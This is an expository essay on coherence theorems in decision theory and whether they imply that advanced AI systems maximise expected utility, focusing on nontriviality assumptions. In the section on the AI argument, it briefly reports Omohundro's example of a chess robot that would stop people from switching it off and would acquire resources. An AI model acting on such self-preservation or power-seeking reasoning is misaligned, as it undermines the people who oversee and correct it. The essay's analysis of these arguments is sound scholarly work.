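# Nontrivial value assumptions in coherence theorems for AI agents

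## What do coherence theorems say about AI agents?

Coherence theorems are results in decision theory, the mathematical study of choice. Roughly, if an agent's choices are consistent in certain ways, it is possible to assign each outcome a number, which economists call its utility, so that the agent always picks the option with the highest average utility. An agent is anything that chooses, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Since about 2007, researchers who worry about the risks of advanced AI have used these theorems to predict what very capable AI systems will be like, but whether the theorems can support such predictions is disputed.

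### Preferences, utilities and policies

Suppose a robot carries parcels through an office building. A parcel can end the day on the recipient's desk, in the mail room, or missing. The robot can take the lift or the stairs from the lobby. The lift always gets the parcel to the mail room. The stairs get it to the desk with probability 0.7, and with probability 0.3 the robot falls and the parcel goes missing.

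A preference compares two options, and the basic relation is "at least as preferred as". The robot strictly prefers the desk to the mail room if it ranks the desk at least as high as the mail room but not vice versa. If it ranks each at least as high as the other, it is indifferent between them.

A utility function assigns each outcome a number that represents how much the agent values it, such as 1 for the desk, 0.6 for the mail room and 0 for a missing parcel. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For the stairs that is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, and for the lift it is 0.6, so a robot that maximises expected utility takes the stairs. If the stairs worked only half the time, their expected utility would drop to 0.5 and the robot would take the lift. The scale is arbitrary. If every utility were multiplied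 by 10 and then increased by 3, the expected utility would be 10 for the stairs and 9 for the lift, so the robot would still take the stairs.

An observer can see the robot's choices but not its utilities. A revealed preference is one the observer infers from a choice between available alternatives. If the robot takes the stairs while the lift is running, the observer can conclude that it ranks the stairs at least as high as the lift, but not that it ranks them strictly higher, because it could have been breaking a tie.

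AI researchers usually describe such situations as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states (the lobby, the desk, the mail room, the parcel missing), a set of actions, and transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state at each time. For example, the robot's policy could be to take the stairs whenever it is in the lobby, or to take the stairs on the first day and the lift on the second.

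### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

The best-known theorem in the area comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who published it in the 1940s. It concerns lotteries, which are options that yield outcomes with known probabilities. The stairs are a lottery, and a certain outcome counts as one too. By the theorem, someone can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if the agent's preferences satisfy four axioms:

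- Completeness: for any lotteries X and Y, the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, or Y at least as high as X.
- Transitivity: if the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, then it ranks X at least as high as Z.
- Continuity: if the agent strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z that leans far enough towards X beats Y, and some mixture that leans far enough towards Z loses to Y.
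- Independence: if the agent strictly prefers X to Y, it still does so when a third lottery Z might replace either one. For any probability p strictly between 0 and 1, it strictly prefers "X with probability p, otherwise Z" to "Y with probability p, otherwise Z".

The robot's utility of 0.6 for the mail room is derived from its choices, on a scale where the desk is 1 and a missing parcel is 0. The robot chooses between the mail room for certain and a lottery that yields the desk with probability p and a missing parcel otherwise. It takes the lottery when p is close to 1 and the mail room when p is close to 0. The axioms guarantee that the robot is indifferent at exactly one value of p in between, and that value is the mail room's utility.

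Results of this form are representation theorems, which show that preferences obeying the axioms can be described as maximising some function. Leonard Savage later proved one that also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences. The agent chooses as if it were maximising the function, but it may not have the function in mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) gives the example of a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. He accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejects every option that costs more than $600,000, and nothing on his list falls in between. His choices fit a price of $510,000 per life as well as they fit $590,000, and he may never have thought of a price at all.

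### The argument about advanced AI

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem gives no reason to think that any real agent obeys its axioms. Writers on AI risk supplied a reason, which is that an agent that violates the axioms will needlessly give up things it wants.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued early on, in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), that any agent must behave as if it maximises expected utility or else be open to exploitation, which he defined as when it "loses resources with no compensating benefit, according to its own values". His simplest example is a circular preference. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep driving from one city to the next, wasting time and fuel.

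In Yudkowsky's version, you prefer onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. You are about to get mushroom, and you pay a penny to switch to pineapple. Someone then offers you a free switch to onion, then another to mushroom, and you accept both. You are back to mushroom, with one penny less. You have followed a dominated strategy, one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect you care about and better in none.

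Circular preferences violate transitivity. To illustrate a violation of independence, Yudkowsky adapts a well-known experiment, the Allais paradox. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. No utility function fits both preferences. If getting nothing has utility 0, the first preference requires the utility of $1 million to be more than 0.9 times that of $5 million. The second requires half the utility of $1 million to be less than 0.45 times that of $5 million, which means the utility of $1 million must be less than 0.9 times that of $5 million.

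To turn this into a loss, suppose that a coin toss decides whether you play at all, and a switch sets whether you play for the sure million or the 90% chance of five million. The switch starts on the sure million. Before the toss, your options are a 50% chance of one million and a 45% chance of five million. You prefer the second, so you pay a penny to move the switch. If you win the toss, your options become a certain million and a 90% chance of five million. Now you prefer the certain million, so you pay another penny to move the switch back. You have lost two cents and have the same prize you would have had if you had left the switch alone.

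From cases like these, the argument about AI goes as follows:

1. An agent that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced artificial agents can be represented as maximising expected utility.

Omohundro supports the second step by appealing to self-improvement. He argued that markets and natural selection remove only the weaknesses that some competitor is currently exploiting, whereas an AI system that can rewrite itself would look for every possible weakness in its design and fix those that don't take too many resources to fix.

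The worry about safety requires a further step, from expected utility to goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes a goal-directed system as one "consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely". Omohundro (2008) opens with his standard example of what could go wrong, a robot built to play chess. The example assumes that the robot already values games of chess. Given that value, it has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it would then play no more chess, and a reason to acquire computing power and energy, because they help with almost any goal.

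The second premise is weaker than it looks. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives conditions under which a system would repair its inconsistencies in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021). The system has to be able to detect the flaw, the realistic losses have to be large enough to bother with, the prospect of loss has to motivate it, and it has to be able to change its own preferences. Its creators could also do the repair. If a condition fails, an incoherent system may stay that way. AI Impacts concludes that there is some pressure towards coherence, but that it could often be too weak to matter.

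### Thornley's objection

In February 2023 Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who posts online as EJT, disputed the first premise. His post, *There are no coherence theorems*, examines the theorems cited for that premise and finds that none of them states it. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem and Savage's theorem both take their axioms as given and derive a representation, and neither contains anything about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments do involve losses. They show that someone with inconsistent degrees of belief will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money, but they constrain only beliefs, not preferences.

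The best remaining candidate for a coherence theorem is the complete class theorem. A reviewer of *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* had already called it debatable whether the von Neumann-Morgenstern result is a coherence theorem, and had pointed to this one instead. According to the theorem, a rule for acting on observations is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility under some assignment of positive probabilities to all possible circumstances. This theorem does involve dominated strategies, but as Thornley points out, it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

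That leaves money-pump arguments, which philosophers base on sequences of trades like the one with the pizza. Someone could deny the premises of these arguments, and Thornley denies one premise of the argument for completeness.

Thornley argues that an agent can violate completeness even though it has to do something when it faces two options, because there are two ways to lack a strict preference. Suppose you have no strict preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If you are indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg will make you prefer the egg. If you still have no strict preference after the dollar is added, you have a preferential gap, and your preferences are incomplete.

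In the money pump against gaps, you strictly prefer A to a slightly worse version, A−, and you have a gap between B and each of them. You first choose between taking A and moving on. If you move on, you choose between B and A−. Your preferences permit moving on and then picking A−, which would leave you with A− when you could have had A.

But nothing in your preferences makes you do it, either. Thornley's agent follows an extra rule never to choose anything strictly worse than an option it has already turned down, so after passing up A, it takes B. Thornley argues that this rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which choices are coming, and it can predict what it would do at each. Suppose the rule did force the agent to take a final option C over a strictly better B. This could only happen if B were strictly worse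 than A. Then C would also be strictly worse than A, and an agent that had looked ahead would have taken A at the start.

So if Thornley is right, an agent with gaps can avoid dominated strategies even though no utility function represents its preferences, and the first premise is false. The arguments for the axioms other than completeness may also be affected. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book gives money-pump arguments for all four axioms, but Thornley notes that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three assume completeness.

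### Words and premises

Some replies to Thornley's post were about its title. One commenter, Habryka, thought it was plainly wrong and wrote that coherence theorems do exist, since the theorems Thornley lists are real and bear on whether agents are coherent. He compared the post to an essay denying that voting impossibility theorems exist on the grounds that their assumptions sometimes fail. Another commenter called this objection a "semantic quibble" combined with a disagreement about who has the burden of proof.

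That seems about right for the title. In a loose sense, a coherence theorem is any theorem that links consistent choice to utility maximisation, and Thornley accepts that the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem qualifies. In the strict sense, it must prove the first premise. Yudkowsky's essay doesn't claim to contain such a theorem. He writes in a note that "Nothing we're walking through here is really a coherence theorem per se", and describes his examples as intuitive arguments that one ought to exist.

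A more important disagreement is over who has the burden of proof. Habryka finds it reasonable to assume complete preferences, and asks for an example of a highly intelligent, economically useful system without them. Others answered that complete preferences take a lot of computation, that humans don't seem to have them, and that a system trained to imitate humans might copy this incompleteness. The question is about what training produces, so a theorem can't settle it.

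Several commenters gave a different reply, arguing that decision theory deals only with outward behaviour. Thornley's agent remembers what it turned down and acts consistently with that, so on this view it looks the same as an agent with complete preferences that it happened to settle on along the way. Thornley answered with the example of an agent that keeps paying to swap vanilla for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla. If its preferences are about flavours, it is wasting money and might change its behaviour, but if they are about sequences of trades, it may be getting exactly what it wants. He argued that a coherence argument yields no predictions until someone specifies what the preferences are about.

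Even if Thornley is wrong and all the premises hold, including completeness, the theorems show only that some utility function represents the agent, not which one. Suppose the parcel robot assigns a utility of 5 to the desk, the mail room and a missing parcel. Both routes then have an expected utility of 5, so the robot maximises expected utility whether it takes the stairs, takes the lift or alternates between them on a whim. It cannot follow a dominated strategy, because no outcome is worse than any other in a respect it cares about. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has made the wider objection that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A constant function is the clearest case, because the same function fits everything the robot could do.

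The standard examples assume, usually in passing, that the agent is not indifferent to everything. Yudkowsky adds in a note that the pizza story assumes an agent that prefers more money to less. In the same essay, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange and has 5 apples and 1 orange after three trades, which he writes is a mistake "if apples have any positive value to her at all". AI Impacts argues that a drive towards coherence would rarely lead to "being indifferent to everything", because AI systems with anything like preferences probably start out caring about ordinary things such as money, points and clicks. That may well be true, but it is a guess about how people will build AI systems, and no coherence theorem implies it. How much must one assume about an agent's values before "some utility function exists" becomes a claim about what the agent will do?

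## Why does an agent that values everything equally count as coherent?

The four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms restrict how an agent's preferences fit together. They don't require the agent to strictly prefer any option to another, so an agent with no strict preferences can satisfy all four.

### Checking the axioms

A parcel robot might not care whether a parcel ends up at the desk, in the mail room or missing, and might also be indifferent between all lotteries over these three outcomes. It would then rank every lottery at least as high as every other.

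- Completeness: the robot must rank any two lotteries in at least one direction. It ranks them in both.
- Transitivity: this could fail only if the robot didn't rank some lottery at least as high as another, and there is no such pair.
- Continuity: this axiom applies only if the robot strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z. It never does, so it can't violate the axiom. Logicians call such a condition vacuously true.
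- Independence: this axiom also starts from a strict preference for X over Y, so it is vacuously true as well.

The robot also satisfies a stronger version of independence from *Money-Pump Arguments*, so it doesn't pass the last test merely because of how the axiom is worded. In this version, an agent ranks X at least as high as Y if and only if it still does so when a third lottery might replace either one. The robot values all lotteries equally, so both sides of the "if and only if" are always true.

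By the theorem, then, some utility function represents the robot's preferences, such as the one that assigns 5 to each outcome. A lottery with probabilities p, q and r for the three outcomes has an expected utility of 5p + 5q + 5r, which is always 5 because the probabilities add up to 1. Any other constant would work too, but the function has to be constant. If the desk had a utility of 6 and the mail room 5, the function would rank the desk strictly higher, even though the robot is indifferent between them.

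The method that gave the mail room a utility of 0.6 doesn't work for this robot, because the robot has no best or worst outcome and is indifferent at every probability. We also can't infer from its choices how likely it thinks anything is, which matters for theorems that derive probabilities from preferences.

### Every policy is optimal

Suppose the robot chooses between the lift and the stairs each morning for ten days. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences of choices, all with the same expected utility. Each is therefore weakly optimal, meaning that no available sequence is better, but not strictly optimal, which would require every other sequence to be worse.

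Expected utility theory normally requires only weak optimality. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) gives the usual rule that you may choose an option if and only if you don't strictly prefer any other available option to it. This rules out many choices for most agents, but none for the indifferent robot, because it never strictly prefers one option to another.

A utility function represents an agent's preferences if it ranks all lotteries exactly as the agent does. It rationalises the agent's choices if each chosen option had the highest expected utility of those available. A constant function represents only a totally indifferent agent. But it gives every option the same expected utility, so it rationalises the choices of every agent, including a robot that strongly prefers to reach the desk and takes the stairs every day. Someone who sees only an agent's choices can therefore never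 rule out a constant function.

### Running the money pump

In Gustafsson's first example of a money pump, set in 1955, a university has offered you a full professorship with a salary of $5,000. You would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because the salary is much higher, so you pay the dean $20 to switch. You prefer an associate professorship at $5,500 to that, because it has more prestige for slightly less money, so you pay another $20. But you prefer the full professorship to the associate professorship, again because of the prestige, so you pay a third time. You now have the contract you started with and $60 less.

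Now suppose you are indifferent to rank, salary and cash. You may accept the same three trades, and the dean again ends up $60 richer. But you rank a professorship without the $60 as high as a professorship with it. You have lost nothing you value, so you haven't followed a dominated strategy.

The trades are the same in both cases, so an observer needs something else to tell which one is a mistake. Your three payments reveal the following:

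1. You rank the assistant professorship with $20 less at least as high as the full professorship.
2. You rank the associate professorship with $40 less at least as high as the assistant professorship with $20 less.
3. You rank the full professorship with $60 less at least as high as the associate professorship with $40 less.

If your preferences are transitive, you must rank being a full professor with $60 less at least as high as being a full professor and keeping the $60. That is a contradiction only if you also strictly prefer to keep the $60. An observer who doesn't assume you do can conclude that your preferences are consistent and you don't mind losing $60.

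Circular preferences also differ from indifference in what they force you to do. Someone with circular preferences who sees all three offers coming can take the first trade and stop, so *Money-Pump Arguments* uses a version of the pump that works even with foresight. The dean first asks for $20 to leave you alone with your full professorship. If you refuse, he offers you the associate professorship, and if you refuse that, the assistant professorship. You know you would accept the last offer, since you prefer the assistant professorship to the full one. Refusing the second offer would therefore make you an assistant professor, and you prefer being an associate professor, so you would accept it. But you would rather pay $20 and remain a full professor than become an associate professor, so you pay at the start, even though refusing all three offers would have let you keep the job for free.

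If you are indifferent to everything, nothing forces you to pay. You may pay, or you may refuse every offer and keep the professorship.

*Money pumping*, a post on the forum LessWrong, requires in its definition that you consider at least one trade advantageous and are indifferent to any you don't. The exploiter can charge only for a trade you consider advantageous. The post adds that the exploiter can usually make an indifferent trade advantageous by including a tiny trinket and getting it back later, but this doesn't work on someone who is indifferent to trinkets.

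### How Gustafsson states the assumption

Gustafsson acknowledges in a footnote that if you don't prefer having more money, "there's nothing irrational about freely losing money". His arguments work with any currency the agent cares about. They rely on what he calls a souring, an option identical to another except that it is certainly worse in some dimension the agent cares about. For example, a professorship with $20 less is a souring of the professorship if you care about money.

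Gustafsson's main premise is the Principle of Unexploitability, which forbids an agent to pay an exploiter for what it could have kept by walking away. The principle applies only if the agent knew what choices it would face, ends up with a souring of what it could have kept (the same thing made worse in some respect), and strictly prefers the unsoured version. An agent that values everything equally has no strict preferences, so it can't violate the principle.

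Gustafsson also assumes that whenever you strictly prefer X to Y, there is a soured (slightly worse) version of X that you still strictly prefer to Y. The idea is that you must prefer X by some margin, so you would pay some amount, perhaps tiny, to get it. This answers the objection that an agent with circular preferences could avoid exploitation by preferring never to pay for anything.

An agent can be exploited without losing money. A robot that cares only about where the parcel ends up won't mind losing cash, but an exploiter could get it to accept a small risk of losing the parcel instead. Gustafsson allows for exploitation through such risks because some agents may care only about things that come in indivisible units.

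A coherence argument about agents with complete preferences doesn't need a separate axiom saying that the agent values something. If such an agent violates transitivity, it ranks X at least as high as Y and Y at least as high as Z, but doesn't rank X at least as high as Z. Because its preferences are complete, it must then strictly prefer Z to X. Violations of independence and continuity already involve a strict preference. Any agent with complete preferences that violates one of these axioms therefore values something, and an exploiter can get it to give up some of what it values.

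AI Impacts spells out similar assumptions in an example where you have circular preferences over fruit and pay a little for each trade. To show that you have lost something, it adds that you prefer any fruit to nothing and that money buys fruit, so the money you spent could have bought fruit you want.

An agent that is indifferent between some options can still have incoherent preferences if it values other options differently. Suppose that, apart from price, you care only about how your coffee tastes. You can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, so you are indifferent within each pair. But you can tell three from one, and you prefer three. These preferences violate transitivity, but they don't form a circle of strict preferences, so the pump above doesn't work on them directly.

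*Money-Pump Arguments* shows how to break the ties by adding small costs. Suppose you are indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, when all are free, but you would pay 10 cents for three lumps rather than take one for free. Then you should prefer one free lump to two lumps for 5 cents, and two lumps for 5 cents to three lumps for 10 cents. These strict preferences form a cycle, so an exploiter can money-pump you. Each step relies on your disliking the cost, so the method doesn't work on an agent that is indifferent to everything.

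### What a claim of coherence must exclude

Shah objected that any behaviour is optimal for some utility function. If constant functions count and "optimal" means only that no alternative is better, this is true whatever the agent does, so it can't support a prediction about the agent's behaviour.

Excluding constant functions or requiring strict optimality gives the claim some content. Suppose someone lets the robot pick any of the three outcomes each day, and it picks the desk on Monday, the mail room on Tuesday and a missing parcel on Wednesday. For all three choices to be weakly optimal, each outcome must have at least as much utility as the other two, so all three utilities must be equal. If constant functions don't count, no utility function over these outcomes fits the robot's choices. If optimality has to be strict, none fits either, because the desk would have to be better than the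 mail room on Monday and worse on Tuesday.

The two requirements can give different answers. Suppose the robot alternates between the lift and the stairs, which still succeed with probability 0.7. If the desk has a utility of 1, the mail room 0.7 and a missing parcel 0, both routes have an expected utility of 0.7, so alternating is weakly optimal under a non-constant function. But no function over these outcomes makes each choice strictly optimal, since the stairs would have to be better one day and worse the next. Requiring strict optimality can exclude too much, however. A robot with ordinary preferences may have to choose between two identical lifts, and neither choice would be strictly optimal.

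Both requirements also depend on what the utilities are assigned to. I've assumed that only the parcel's final location matters. AI Impacts points out that a utility function could instead rate the agent's exact history above every other. Such a function isn't constant, and it makes whatever the agent did strictly optimal.

The indifferent robot is consistent with the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, because its preferences satisfy the axioms and a utility function represents them. The example gives no reason to think that real agents are indifferent to everything. People often refuse bad trades, and an AI system might too. But predicting what a coherent agent will do requires a premise about what it values, and the evidence for that premise has to come from outside the axioms.

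### Indifference and incomparability

An agent can also lack a strict preference because it can't compare two options, as in Thornley's example of the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. Unlike indifference, incomparability violates completeness. But in both cases the agent might take the egg today and the album tomorrow.

Thornley told the two apart with a small-improvement test, adding a dollar to the egg. The first step is to check that the agent strictly prefers A with the bonus to A alone. Otherwise, its choice between A with the bonus and B reveals nothing.

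| Agent | A with a bonus, or A alone? | A with a bonus, or B? |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent between A and B, but values the bonus | Takes the bonus | Takes A with the bonus |
| Cannot compare A and B, but values the bonus | Takes the bonus | May take either |
| Indifferent to everything | May take either | May take either |

In ordinary speech, people don't always distinguish indifference from a failure to compare. You might call yourself indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and say the same if the Boston trip cost a dollar, even though you would rather not pay the dollar. *Money-Pump Arguments* treats this kind of indifference as exploitable in the same way as a failure to compare, because a small cost doesn't settle the choice.

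The test can't be run on a totally indifferent agent, because no bonus makes it strictly prefer anything. A tester who skipped the first step might see the agent choose B over A plus a dollar and wrongly conclude that it couldn't compare A and B.

An agent that can't compare any two different lotteries violates completeness, so no utility function represents its preferences. Yet it can't follow a dominated strategy, because it doesn't consider any lottery worse than another. It is therefore a counterexample to the claim, taken literally, that agents without a utility function are liable to follow dominated strategies.

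An agent that values everything equally is a weak counterexample, though, because it counts as coherent partly by convention. Gustafsson stipulates that if an agent can't compare two options, there must be some way to make one of them worse that leaves the agent still unable to compare them. Otherwise, he counts the agent as indifferent between them. Nothing can be made worse for an agent that values nothing, so by this convention it is indifferent between all options and its preferences are complete. None of its choices could show whether that description is correct.

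## Which representation theorems need a nontriviality axiom, and what fails without it?

A nontriviality axiom requires an agent to strictly prefer something to something else. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem doesn't need one, but theorems that derive an agent's beliefs from its preferences do. Their proofs use the bets an agent would take to determine how likely it thinks an event is, which is impossible if the agent doesn't care whether it wins.

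### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

The theorem guarantees that a utility function exists and is unique up to a positive affine transformation, which means multiplying it by a positive number and then adding a number. This is true even of the totally indifferent parcel robot, because only constant functions represent its preferences, and adding 2 turns a constant 5 into a constant 7.

Briggs (2014), in *Representation Theorems*, nevertheless lists Non-Triviality among the theorem's axioms. This axiom requires the agent to strictly prefer some certain outcome to another. The proof begins by picking two gambles, one strictly better than the other. It gives them utilities of 1 and 0 and measures all other gambles against them, which is how the mail room got its utility of 0.6. An agent that is indifferent to everything satisfies all the other axioms on Briggs's list but has no such pair,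 so the proof can't start. The theorem would still be true without Non-Triviality, because one extra line in the proof can cover this case by giving every gamble the same utility.

### Savage's theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes probabilities as given, while Savage's derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences. Most coherence writing on the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum relies on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, according to the post there *Savage’s Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*.

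In Savage's theory, a state is a full description of how things might be, and an event is a set of states, such as all those in which it rains tomorrow. An act assigns a consequence to each state. A bet on rain, for example, might give you lunch if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020), in *Savage for dummies and experts*, state six axioms for acts with finitely many possible consequences:

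- P1: the agent's ranking of acts is complete and transitive.
- P2, the sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same consequence on some event, replacing it in both by another shared consequence doesn't change how the agent ranks them.
- P3: if an act yields one consequence throughout an event, replacing it with a better one makes the act better, unless the event is null (roughly, unless the agent gives it no chance of happening).
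- P4: which of two events the agent would rather bet on doesn't depend on the prize.
- P5, nontriviality: the agent strictly prefers some consequence to another.
- P6: if the agent strictly prefers one act to another, it can divide the states into finitely many events so small that changing either act on just one of them, to any consequence, doesn't affect the preference.

Savage then defines belief in terms of preference. You consider rain at least as likely as snow if you rank "lunch if it rains, otherwise nothing" at least as high as "lunch if it snows, otherwise nothing". The definition only makes sense if you prefer lunch to nothing, and P5 guarantees that you prefer some prize to another.

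Suppose getting lunch has a utility of 1 and getting nothing has a utility of 0. A bet that pays lunch if it rains is then worth 0.1 to you if you think rain has a probability of 0.1, and 0.9 if you think it has a probability of 0.9. Someone can find out which you believe by offering you a choice between this bet and one that pays the same lunch if a fair coin lands heads, which is worth 0.5. You choose the coin bet if your probability of rain is 0.1 and the rain bet if it is 0.9.

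Now suppose lunch and nothing both have a utility of 5. The bet is worth 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 5 at a probability of 0.1, and 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5 at a probability of 0.9. The coin toss is also worth 5, so you may choose either one, whatever you think about the weather.

The same problem shows up in a formula that Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, adapts from the philosopher Frank Ramsey:

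probability of winning = (utility of the bet − utility of losing) / (utility of winning − utility of losing)

We can calculate an agent's probability of winning a bet by subtracting the utility of losing from the utility of the bet, then dividing by the utility of winning minus the utility of losing. If winning has utility 1 and losing has utility 0, a bet worth 0.9 gives a probability of 0.9. If every outcome has utility 5, the bet is also worth 5, and the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined.

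An observer can find someone's probability for an event as precisely as they like by asking a series of yes-or-no questions. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, a chapter of lecture notes, gives the example of someone who assigns an event a probability of 0.77. This person says yes when asked whether the probability is at least 1/2, and yes again for 3/4. They then say no to 7/8, 13/16 and 25/32, and yes to 49/64. These six answers put the probability between about 0.765 and 0.781.

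Someone can ask each question by offering you a choice. To find out whether you think rain has a probability of at least 3/4, they can offer you either lunch if it rains or lunch unless two fair coins both land heads. (Savage's axioms imply that the agent can divide the states into 2, 4, 8 or more events that it considers equally likely, so he doesn't need to assume that there are fair coins.) If you don't care about lunch, you might choose either option each time, so your six choices could lead to any of 64 intervals between 0 and 1.

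### What fails without P5

An event is null if the agent is indifferent between any two acts that differ only on that event. Under Savage's axioms, an agent's null events are exactly those it gives a probability of 0. But if an agent is indifferent between all acts, every event is null, including the event that contains all the states, which must have a probability of 1.

The definition of "more likely" fails too. What Savage calls a qualitative probability must rank the event that must happen strictly above the event that can't happen. A totally indifferent agent has no preference between a bet on the first, which guarantees lunch, and a bet on the second, which guarantees nothing, so its preferences don't give that strict ranking.

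Total indifference satisfies Savage's other five axioms, much as it satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's. P1 and P2 hold because all acts are ranked equally. P3 holds because it applies only to events that aren't null, and every event is null for a totally indifferent agent. P4 and P6 hold because they apply only if the agent has a strict preference.

Such an agent still has an expected utility representation. You can assign any probabilities to the events and the same utility to every consequence, and all acts will have equal expected utility, which matches the agent's indifference. So P5 is needed for the probabilities to be unique, not for a representation to exist.

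Some authors define representations in a way that hides this distinction. Abdellaoui and Wakker list P5 among the axioms that hold whenever a representation exists, which is correct only because their definition requires the utility function to be non-constant.

P5 could instead say that the agent strictly prefers some act to another. The two versions are equivalent for acts with finitely many possible consequences. If the agent were indifferent between all consequences, you could use P3 to replace one act's consequences with another's, one event at a time, without changing the act's rank. The agent would then be indifferent between all acts.

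P5 assumes that constant acts exist, which are acts that yield the same consequence in every state. Savage compares consequences by comparing these acts, so he needs one for each consequence. Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, object that some of them are absurd. For example, the theory requires an act by which you arrive by plane even if your flight is cancelled.

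Two constant acts are provably enough, as long as the agent strictly prefers one to the other. The theory can then assign a utility to every feasible consequence, meaning one that some act yields on an event that isn't null. This covers all the consequences that matter to an ordinary agent. A totally indifferent agent has no feasible consequences, because every event is null for it.

### Why P5 isn't enough for unique beliefs

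Suppose there are only two states, rain and no rain, and two consequences, lunch and nothing. You rank the four possible acts from best to worst: lunch for certain, lunch if it rains, lunch if it doesn't rain, nothing for certain. You prefer lunch to nothing, so P5 holds. But any probability of rain strictly between 0.5 and 1 fits your ranking.

P6 rules out this case because it requires that the agent can divide the states into ever smaller events. Abdellaoui and Wakker replace P6 with weaker conditions that allow some finite sets of states, such as the six faces of a fair die. If an agent is indifferent between bets on any two faces, it must assign each face a probability of 1/6. P5 is necessary here too, because an agent that doesn't care whether it wins the prize would be indifferent between these bets even if it believed the die was loaded.

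Baccelli (2021) argues in *Expected Utility in 3D* that even all of Savage's axioms don't settle what an agent believes. They yield a unique probability only if a prize has the same utility in every state. Suppose you are indifferent between getting lunch only if it rains and getting lunch only if it doesn't. You might think rain has a probability of 0.5 and value lunch at 1 either way. Or you might think rain has a probability of 0.25 and value lunch at 2 when it rains and 2/3 when it doesn't. The second explanation also makes the two bets equal, since 0.25 × 2 and 0.75 × 2/3 are both 0.5.

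You can do the same for any agent that satisfies Savage's axioms. If you replace its probability for each state with another positive one and multiply its utilities in that state by the old probability divided by the new one, you get exactly the same preferences.

Utility can also be constant within a single state. As Baccelli points out, an agent that gives a state a probability of 0 behaves just like one that thinks the state possible but values all consequences equally there. Someone who ignores what a bet pays after an earthquake may be sure there won't be an earthquake, or may expect not to care about the payout if an earthquake happens. P5 doesn't distinguish these cases, because it only requires the agent to prefer some consequence to another overall.

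### Ramsey, Anscombe and Aumann, and Jeffrey

Ramsey proposed a theory of this kind in the 1920s. His first axiom, as Elliott quotes it, is "There is an ethically neutral proposition p believed to degree 1/2". A proposition is ethically neutral if you don't care whether it is true for its own sake. An example, for most people, is "this coin will land heads".

By Ramsey's definition, you believe it to degree 1/2 if you strictly prefer one outcome to another, say cake to bread, but don't mind whether you get cake on heads and bread on tails or the other way round. If P is your probability for heads and U is your utility function, the two bets have the same expected utility:

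P × U(cake) + (1 − P) × U(bread) = P × U(bread) + (1 − P) × U(cake)

This simplifies to (2P − 1) × (U(cake) − U(bread)) = 0. If cake is better than bread, P must be 1/2, but if they are equally good, the equation is true for every P. This is why Ramsey's definition requires a strict preference, so his axiom already implies nontriviality.

Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann published a simpler theory in 1963, which uses lotteries with known probabilities to measure beliefs about events whose probabilities aren't given. MIT OpenCourseWare describes the method, which starts with "any two consequences", one of which the agent strictly prefers. To find your probability for rain, you compare getting lunch if it rains with a lottery that gives you lunch with a known probability. The lottery probability at which you are indifferent is your probability for rain. If you don't care whether you get lunch,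 you are indifferent at every lottery probability, so the method can't determine your probability for rain.

In Richard Jeffrey's theory, the agent ranks propositions, including propositions about what it does. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the theory's representation theorem. Jeffrey requires that "there is a good proposition, G, of which the denial is bad". A proposition is good if the agent ranks it above a proposition that is certainly true, such as "it will rain or it won't", and bad if the agent ranks it below.

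You would be glad to learn that you got the job you applied for (proposition G) and sorry to learn that you didn't. In Jeffrey's theory, the value of a tautology is the average of the values of G and its denial, weighted by their probabilities. If you valued G and its denial equally, this average would be the same whatever their probabilities.

Jeffrey's condition excludes total indifference, but it doesn't make probabilities unique. Suppose the certain truth has a value of 0, so the values of G and its denial, weighted by their probabilities, must average to 0. They do if G has a probability of 0.5 and the values are 1 for G and −1 for its denial. They also do if G has a probability of 0.75 and the values are 2/3 and −2. Both assignments rank G first, the certain truth second and the denial of G last. A larger set of propositions can rule out some of the alternatives, but Elliott notes that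 Jeffrey gives no conditions strong enough to leave only one probability function.

### Zero-probability branches

Savage's theory needs a nontriviality axiom to get unique beliefs. Nontriviality can also serve as a test of whether other axioms are acceptable. The economist Peter Hammond uses it this way in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (1988), which derives expected utility from an agent's behavior in decision trees, diagrams that branch wherever the agent makes a choice or chance decides something.

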